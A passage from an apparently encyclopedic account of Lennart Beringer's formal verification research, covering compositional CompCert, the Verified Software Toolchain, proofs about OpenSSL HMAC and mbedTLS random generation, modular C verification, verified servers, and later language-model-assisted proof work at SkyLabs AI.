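The function `total` returns 5. In CompCert's model of C, every local variable starts in its own block of memory. The compiler then moves `kept` into a register because the program never takes its address. It must leave `sent` in memory so that `fill` can write to it.

To prove this step correct, one has to show that when `fill` returns, the block for `kept` in the source program still holds the same value as the register in the compiled program. CompCert's proof ensured this by assuming that a call to another module never changes memory that compilation removes. But `fill` legitimately sets its own variable `h`, which the compiler also moves into a register, and this violates the assumption.

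Early versions of CompCert avoided such problems by letting programs exchange only numbers with external functions. This was enough to read a sensor in a small embedded device, but not to use the Linux call `read`, which takes a pointer and writes data to memory at that address.

Beringer and colleagues began by changing the semantics. In their "core semantics", each module has a private state, such as its local variables, and shares the rest of memory. A module runs until it calls an outside function, then waits, and resumes with a return value and a memory that may have changed. The caller's semantics does not depend on the language the outside function is written in. The model also describes a thread that waits for a lock.

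Their correctness condition requires that whenever the source version of a module calls a function, the compiled version calls the same function with matching arguments. The two versions must also be able to resume in agreement after almost any change the function makes to memory, provided that the source and compiled memories still match and the private parts are unchanged.

CompCert translates a program through a series of intermediate languages, so the proofs for each phase must combine into one for the whole compiler. Combining them was the hardest part, because after an outside call the memory is known for the first and last versions of the program, but the proof must construct a suitable memory for the version in between. The team proved in Coq that such a memory always exists. The work led to several changes in CompCert's memory model, which Leroy included in CompCert 2.0. The team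 then adapted the proof of one of the most complicated phases, but left most of the others for later.

A larger gap remained because the proof assumed that outside functions leave a caller's private memory unchanged, but did not establish this for compiled functions. It therefore did not cover the case where CompCert compiles both files.

*Compositional CompCert* (Stewart, Beringer and colleagues, 2015) closed this gap by tracking which module owns each block of memory. When `total` calls `fill(&sent)`, the block for `sent` becomes public, along with anything reachable from it through pointers. The block for `kept` stays private to `total`, and `h` is private to `fill`. The proof allows `fill` to write to `h` and `sent`, but not to `kept`. The compiler then guarantees about `fill` exactly what it assumes about `fill` when it compiles `total`.

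From this they derived a linking theorem. If each source module has a correct translation, linking the translations gives a program that behaves like the linked source modules. Some modules can be in C and others in assembly.

The theorem requires each source module to write only to memory that it allocated or can reach through global variables or pointers it has received. Safe Clight programs always do so, but assembly code might not. In one example, an assembly function writes 42 to a fixed address, where another module happens to store an unused variable. The program works until an optimisation removes the variable, and then it crashes. The team saw the same behaviour with the standard compiler gcc, and argued that the assembly function was at fault.

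Adapting CompCert's proofs took about ten person-months and made the proofs of individual phases roughly twice as long. The adapted compiler produced code only for x86 processors and still lacked three of CompCert's optimisations. In *Lightweight verification of separate compilation* (2016), Kang, Kim and colleagues objected that this approach requires major changes to CompCert, and proposed a simpler method for C files compiled separately by the same compiler. Their method is less general, since *Compositional CompCert* also allows modules in different languages.

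Both Princeton papers laid the groundwork for programs with several threads, but only for those whose threads coordinate their access to shared memory. A 2024 talk abstract from the programming conference SPLASH lists this as a limitation of the 2014 work. The restriction was deliberate, because the VST's logic can be used to prove that a program meets it.

Beringer was first author of the 2014 paper and second author, after Stewart, of the 2015 paper. Stewart claims the linking theory and the ownership-based proof method among the main contributions of his dissertation, *Verified Separate Compilation for C*.

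### The 2014 interview

In May 2014 Muehlhauser interviewed Beringer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. He asked about the VST's achievements, near-term goals, motivation and possible effects over ten years, and about similar projects elsewhere. Neither man mentioned AI in the questions or answers.

Beringer described the project as combining two developments. Program logics had been of limited use for decades, partly because they could not deal with pointers one module at a time. Separation logic had offered a solution about ten years earlier. Meanwhile, proof assistants had become powerful enough to handle real programming languages, as Leroy had shown with CompCert.

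For the next year or two, he wanted to find common patterns in proofs and use them to automate more of the work. He was also working with Leroy and others to extend CompCert to linking and shared-memory threads. He thought open-source implementations of published standards would make good test cases, and that proofs about them could increase public trust in widely used libraries. The group later produced such a proof for part of the OpenSSL cryptography library.

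Asked how the world might differ in ten years, Beringer mostly described who could benefit, without predicting how many people would use the tools:

- **C programmers** could verify high-assurance software or medium-sized programs such as cryptography libraries. Those who generate code automatically could verify the generator once, which would save them from checking each program it produces.
- **Functional programmers** could prove that fast C code agrees with a simpler version in OCaml or Haskell, and perhaps verify systems that combine both.
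- **System designers** could describe components much more precisely than C header files allow. They could then replace a component without harming the rest of the system, as long as the new one met the same specification.
- **Educators** could use specifications to divide a subject such as operating systems into separate units and explain how the parts depend on each other.

He knew of no other project that combined such an expressive logic for a mainstream language with a machine-checked soundness proof, a verified optimising compiler and enough automation to verify nontrivial programs. Many groups had some of these features. Microsoft's tools, including VCC and Dafny, had "excellent proof automation" but no machine-checked soundness proof. Other Microsoft groups were already using proof assistants, and he thought the company might eventually combine the two into a complete toolchain for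 C#.

Adam Chlipala's Bedrock system helps people build verified assembly code and can connect pieces of code in ways that C's function-call rules do not allow. Beringer credited Chlipala's group with pioneering techniques for large Coq proofs, some of which the VST was adopting. The VST also used ideas from Charge!, Jesper Bengtson's separation logic for Java. Beringer named Vellum, a University of Pennsylvania project, among related work on compilers. It applied CompCert's principles to LLVM, a widely used compiler infrastructure whose designers had not planned for formal verification.

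## Verified cryptography, modular C programs and later posts, 2015 to 2026

In the 2014 interview, Beringer had suggested cryptography libraries as programs that C programmers could verify with the VST. His next large project used it to verify part of OpenSSL. In *Verified correctness and security of OpenSSL HMAC* (2015), Beringer, Petcher and colleagues proved that the code for the HMAC function computes what the official standard prescribes, and that the function is secure under stated assumptions about the hash function SHA-256.

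### A security proof for OpenSSL code

HMAC lets the receiver of a message check who sent it. The two sides share a secret key k. The sender computes a 32-byte tag from k and the message m, and attaches it to the message. The receiver computes the tag again and accepts the message if the two tags agree. The formula is

HMAC(k, m) = H((k ⊕ opad) ‖ H((k ⊕ ipad) ‖ m))

H is SHA-256, which turns a message of any length into 32 bytes. The symbol ‖ joins two byte strings, ⊕ is bitwise exclusive or, and opad and ipad are fixed constants.

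An attacker might succeed because the C code computes something else, or because the formula itself is weak. Proving each part separately would still leave a gap if the two proofs used slightly different definitions of HMAC. The team therefore did everything in Coq and joined the results into a chain:

1. The C program computes HMAC as the US standard FIPS 198-1 defines it. This proof uses the VST's program logic.
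2. The standard's definition agrees with a more abstract one that Mihir Bellare and other cryptographers had used in their security proofs.
3. The abstract version is a pseudorandom function if SHA-256 has certain properties.
4. CompCert preserves the program's behaviour, so the result also holds for the assembly code.

In the definition of a pseudorandom function, an attacker submits messages and receives answers either from HMAC with a secret random key or from a truly random function, then guesses which it was. If the attacker guesses "HMAC" 51% of the time when it is HMAC and 50% of the time when it is not, the attacker's advantage is 0.01. HMAC is pseudorandom if every practical attacker has a negligible advantage. This also rules out forging tags, since nobody can predict a random function's answers.

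The theorem in step 3 bounds an attacker's advantage against HMAC by the sum of three advantages against SHA-256. Two of them measure how well an attacker can tell the compression function, which SHA-256 applies to each block of the message, from a random function. The third is the chance of finding two messages with the same hash under a secret key. Nobody knows how to prove that these advantages are small, but cryptographers commonly assume they are.

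| Part of the work | Lines of C | Lines of Coq |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-256: specification and program proof | 248 | 6,574 |
| HMAC: specification | 25 | 533 |
| HMAC: program proof | 134 | 2,832 |
| Security definitions and proof (step 3) | none | 472 |
| Agreement of the two definitions (step 2) | none | 4,010 |

Appel had already completed the SHA-256 part. Step 2 took over eight times as much Coq as step 3, largely because the cryptographers' definition works on bits and the standard's on bytes. For example, SHA-256 pads each message to fill its last block, and the security proof requires that different messages remain different after padding. This can fail when two messages of different lengths become the same bytes after conversion from bits. The team had to restrict the theorem to messages whose length is a multiple of 8 bits, the only ones the C program can receive. The Coq proof distinguishes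 five cases to deal with padding, which Bellare and his co-authors had covered in one sentence.

The theorem applies to OpenSSL 0.9.1c, from March 1999, which the team simplified further to work only with SHA-256. They left out the "engines" of later versions, which connect components while the program runs. They also did not analyse side channels, such as the time a computation takes, or secrets that remain in memory afterwards.

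The definition of security is also disputed. Daniel Bernstein, and separately Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, had argued that guarantees like Bellare's have little practical value because they do not properly account for attackers who do large computations in advance. Beringer and colleagues conceded that this "may well be true". A better definition would require a new security statement and proof, but the rest of the chain could stay the same.

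### Random numbers

Cryptographic keys must be unpredictable, and computers usually generate them by stretching a short random seed into a long sequence. Testing cannot establish that such a generator is secure, because one with a backdoor can pass statistical tests. In *Verified Correctness and Security of mbedTLS HMAC-DRBG* (2017), Ye, Green, Beringer and three colleagues built a similar chain of proofs for a generator that the US standards agency NIST had published. They verified the C code in the mbedTLS library and reused the OpenSSL proof for the calls to HMAC.

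The generator keeps a secret key k and a block v. It produces each new block by computing HMAC(k, v), and replaces k after every request. An attacker's advantage in telling the output from random bits is at most

q × (a + (1 + b)² / 2^η)

where q is the number of requests, b the number of blocks per request, η the block length in bits and a the greatest advantage against HMAC. The fraction bounds the chance that a block repeats. In the team's example, an attacker has a million one-gigahertz processors for a year and the generator answers 2⁴⁸ requests. The advantage is then about 2⁻⁵², provided that nobody has better attacks on SHA-256 than the generic ones.

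This result assumes that k and v start out perfectly random. In practice, a function called Instantiate computes them from the seed, using HMAC with a fixed, public key. Existing proofs that HMAC can safely process a seed in this way require a random key. Ye and colleagues therefore proved that the C version of Instantiate follows the standard, but not that the standard's method is secure. They also had to remove the C keyword `volatile` because the VST could not handle it. The original code used `volatile` to stop the compiler from deleting the instructions that erase a secret.

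The security proof took about five person-months. A newcomer to the VST did the C proof in one month, and connecting the parts took about another month.

### Verifying one file at a time

After his work on CompCert made it possible to compile C files separately and keep the compiler's guarantee, Beringer made it possible to verify them separately too. His paper "Verified Software Units" appeared in 2021 at ESOP, a programming-languages conference. In a May 2021 talk, *Compositional verification of modular C programs using VST and VSU*, he explained the method with a stack, a data structure that returns the most recently added item first. Its header file declares a stack type without showing what it contains, along with three functions: `newstack` creates an empty stack, `push` adds an integer, and `pop` removes the latest one and returns it.

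`Stack.c` implements the stack as a linked list, but code in other files should not depend on this. C does not prevent programmers from relying on the list's layout, and a proof can also depend on it by mentioning the list.

A Verified Software Unit (VSU) avoids this with an abstract predicate. Write stack(p, σ) for "p points to a stack that holds the sequence σ". The interface gives the predicate's name and perhaps some general facts about it, but not its definition. In simplified notation, the functions could have these specifications:

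| Call | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| `newstack()` | no memory needed from the caller | stack(r, [ ]), where r is the result |
| `push(p, i)` | stack(p, σ) | stack(p, i·σ) |
| `pop(p)` | stack(p, i·σ) | stack(p, σ), and the result is i |

Suppose a program creates a stack p, pushes 5 and then pushes 7. The table gives stack(p, [7, 5]), which is enough to prove that `pop(p)` returns 7 and leaves stack(p, [5]), without any reference to a linked list.

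Inside `Stack.c`, the predicate does have a definition. It could be p ↦ q ∗ list(q, σ) in separation logic, which means that p contains some address q and a linked list holding σ starts at q. The proof that each function in the file meets its specification uses this definition. If someone later replaces the list with another data structure and proves the same specifications, proofs about other files remain valid.

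Files also depend on each other. For example, `push` may get memory for a new list cell from an allocator in another file. The proof for `Stack.c` then assumes only the allocator's interface. When a user links the two units, a mostly automatic procedure checks that the allocator provides what the stack needs. The result is another VSU, which can be linked in turn. Once the program is complete, the VST's soundness theorem applies to it as if someone had verified it in one piece.

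The specification that one file offers may not be exactly the one another file expects. Beringer and Appel dealt with this in "Abstraction and Subsumption in Modular Verification of C Programs", a conference paper of 2019 that became a journal article in 2021. One specification subsumes another if every function that meets the first also meets the second. Suppose a file offers

{x ≥ 0} f(x) {result = x + 1}

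and its user expects

{x ≥ 10} f(x) {result > 10}.

The first subsumes the second, because x ≥ 10 implies both x ≥ 0 and x + 1 > 10. The user can therefore rely on the weaker specification without anyone verifying f again. A function can also have several specifications at different levels of detail. Beringer compared subsumption to subtyping, which lets a program use a value of a more specific type where it needs a more general one.

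He also applied these ideas to objects. C has no built-in objects, but programmers imitate them by giving each one a pointer to a table of functions. In his example, a `Point` has the functions `get` and `set`. One implementation stores the number itself, and another stores its negative along with a flag named `intmin`, presumably because the smallest C integer has no positive counterpart. The same call to `get` through the table can run either version.

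The specification of an object must therefore include the specifications of the functions in its table. Those functions take the object as an argument, so their specifications refer to the object's own. The VST's logic supports such circular definitions. Beringer's method hides the stored data and lets a subtype add functions to the table, so both kinds of `Point` can share one interface in the same program.

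By 2024 the VST project was distributing a library of C modules in this form. VST's release notes describe it as a verified library that users can link with their own verified code.

### DeepSpec and a networked server

Beringer was associate director of The Science of Deep Specification, or DeepSpec, a large research project funded by the US National Science Foundation. Its members, at several universities, wanted to connect proofs about applications, compilers, operating systems and hardware. Proofs about each layer would assume the specification of the layer below.

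As a first step towards a verified web server, *From C to Interaction Trees* (Koh, Li and colleagues, 2018) verified a much simpler server in C. The server stores each client's fixed-length message and replies with the previously stored one. Beringer was one of the paper's nine authors, and the team described this as the first VST proof about a program that interacts with the outside world.

The specification describes a server that handles one request at a time. The C program is more complicated because it keeps several connections open and messages arrive in pieces. It repeatedly queries the operating system for ready connections, reads or writes what it can, and stores unfinished messages in buffers.

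The team related the two using interaction trees, which list the events a program may perform next and, for each possible response, what it may do after that. The VST proof starts with a precondition containing a tree of permitted network events. Each successful call to receive or send data uses up the corresponding event and leaves the remaining tree. The completed proof shows that the program never performs an event outside the tree.

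A second proof, in Coq alone, relates this detailed tree to the simple specification. It allows for a network that can delay messages and reorder those from different clients. Together, the two proofs establish that any exchange the clients can observe could also have come from the server that handles one request at a time.

A server that never answers satisfies this theorem, because clients cannot tell it apart from a network that has lost every message. The team also assumed that the operating system's network functions work correctly. They ran the server on CertiKOS, an operating system with its own correctness proof, but had only partly connected one of its network functions to the VST proof. CertiKOS had no verified implementation of TCP, the protocol that carries the messages.

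Besides proving the server correct, Koh and colleagues tested it with random messages. They found no bugs, so they inserted 12 typical programming errors one at a time to see whether the tests would catch them. With eleven of the errors, the server never passed more than two tests before failing one. The remaining error sometimes stopped the server from responding, which the specification permits, and the tests took up to five minutes to find it.

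In 2021 Beringer also co-authored *Verifying an HTTP key-value server with interaction trees and VST* with Zhang, Honoré and others. The work extended the approach to a server that stores and retrieves data using a subset of HTTP, and produced a verified library of C string functions.

The first server paper appeared at Certified Programs and Proofs (CPP), a conference on machine-checked proofs. Beringer was a conference chair for CPP 2022.

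### Networks and concurrent data, 2023 and 2024

A 2021 biography published with Beringer's talk lists P4, a language for programming network switches, among his current topics. In 2023 Qinshi Wang, Beringer, Appel and others published "Foundational Verification of Stateful P4 Packet Processing", which presents a program logic for P4 with a soundness proof in Coq. The logic can handle programs that keep information from one packet to the next, such as a firewall that admits incoming traffic only if someone inside the network has recently contacted the sender.

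Beringer wrote "Compositional Verification of Concurrent C Programs with Search Structure Templates" (2024) with Duc-Than Nguyen, William Mansky and Shengyi Wang. It concerns data structures that several threads search and change at once. The method separates the proof about how threads lock parts of the structure from the proof about how the structure stores data, so in principle one locking proof can serve both a tree and a list. The team found that some common operations do not divide neatly this way.

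Derecho is a C++ system that keeps copies of data consistent across several computers. The computers coordinate through a shared table, and each holds a copy of it. In "Verifying a C Implementation of Derecho's Coordination Mechanism Using VST and Coq" (2024), Ramana Nagasamudram, Beringer and others rewrote this table in C and verified the new version, not Derecho's original C++ code.

### SkyLabs AI

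Beringer joined SkyLabs AI in 2024 and now works there as a Senior Formal Methods Scientist, according to his biography for *Neurosymbolic C++ Verification using Rocq*. Beringer, Haag and colleagues (2026) presented that talk at a conference in Annapolis on 12 May 2026. Simplify, a jobs site, lists the company as founded in 2024, with 11 to 50 employees.

He probably moved from Princeton around mid-2024. The programme of the NASA Formal Methods conference in June still gave Princeton as his affiliation, but the computer science department's July directory did not list him. A November 2025 copy of Princeton's faculty page does list him, but it was probably out of date, since the 2026 biography describes Princeton as his previous post.

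The biography describes his work as combining AI agents with conventional formal verification. The company's tools build on BRiCk, a program logic for C++ that uses ideas from CompCert and the VST. BRiCk is built on Iris, a general framework for separation logic in Rocq. Users have applied BRiCk to the C++ standard library and to parts of a hypervisor, the software that runs several operating systems on one machine.

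A conventional program handles routine proof steps, and a language model helps with the harder ones. One of these is finding a loop invariant, a statement that is true before and after every pass through a loop. Consider a loop that adds up the n elements of an array:

```c
int s = 0;
int i = 0;
while (i < n) { s = s + a[i]; i = i + 1; }
```

A natural invariant is that s is the sum of the first i elements. When the loop ends, i is at least n, but the proof needs i to be exactly n, so the invariant must also include i ≤ n. The slides for the talk, by Beringer and colleagues, show a model's invariant failing because the proof could not establish i = n. The model corrected the invariant after receiving the failed attempt and the reason it failed.

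In this arrangement, a conventional program runs the proof and calls the model only to answer specific questions. The team also described agents that control a whole proof, choose which tools to use and backtrack when an attempt fails. This is more flexible but uses more of the model's output. Either way, Rocq checks the finished proof, so nobody has to trust the model's reasoning as long as it cannot change the specification or add assumptions.

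The team expected people to focus on specifications while agents fill in the proofs. They thought agents might later write specifications too, but considered that task more subjective. Beringer and colleagues wrote in the talk's abstract that agents can be highly effective when combined with algorithmic tools, but neither the abstract nor the slides include success rates.

### The VST in 2026

Work on the VST continued after Beringer left Princeton, and the university's repository had reached version 2.15 by January 2025. Version 3 replaces much of the underlying logic with Iris, which gives users proof tools and methods for concurrent programs that researchers developed for many languages. Mansky, a co-author of the server and search-structure papers, proposed this change in a 2022 paper. In 2024 he and Ke Du published a version of the VST's program logic in Iris that still uses CompCert's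 definition of C.

The new version was still in beta in 2026. Rocq's *package coq-vst* (2025) dates the release of 3.1beta2 to June 2025, and GitPedia's *VST* (2026), a copy of the project's page from June 2026, still lists it as the latest release. The page names Appel, Beringer and seven others as contributors, but the list goes back to the project's early years, so it does not show who maintains the VST now.

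Anyone may use the VST itself, but according to its download page, CompCert's licence restricts the tool that translates C files into Coq. People may use that tool for research, teaching, personal purposes or evaluation without obtaining a licence. Other users need one.

Researchers are also still working on the theory behind the VST. Its original logic relied on indirection theory, a way of modelling memory that contains assertions about memory, such as the locks Beringer described in 2014. *Iris on Indirection Theory* (2026) combines this older model with Iris.
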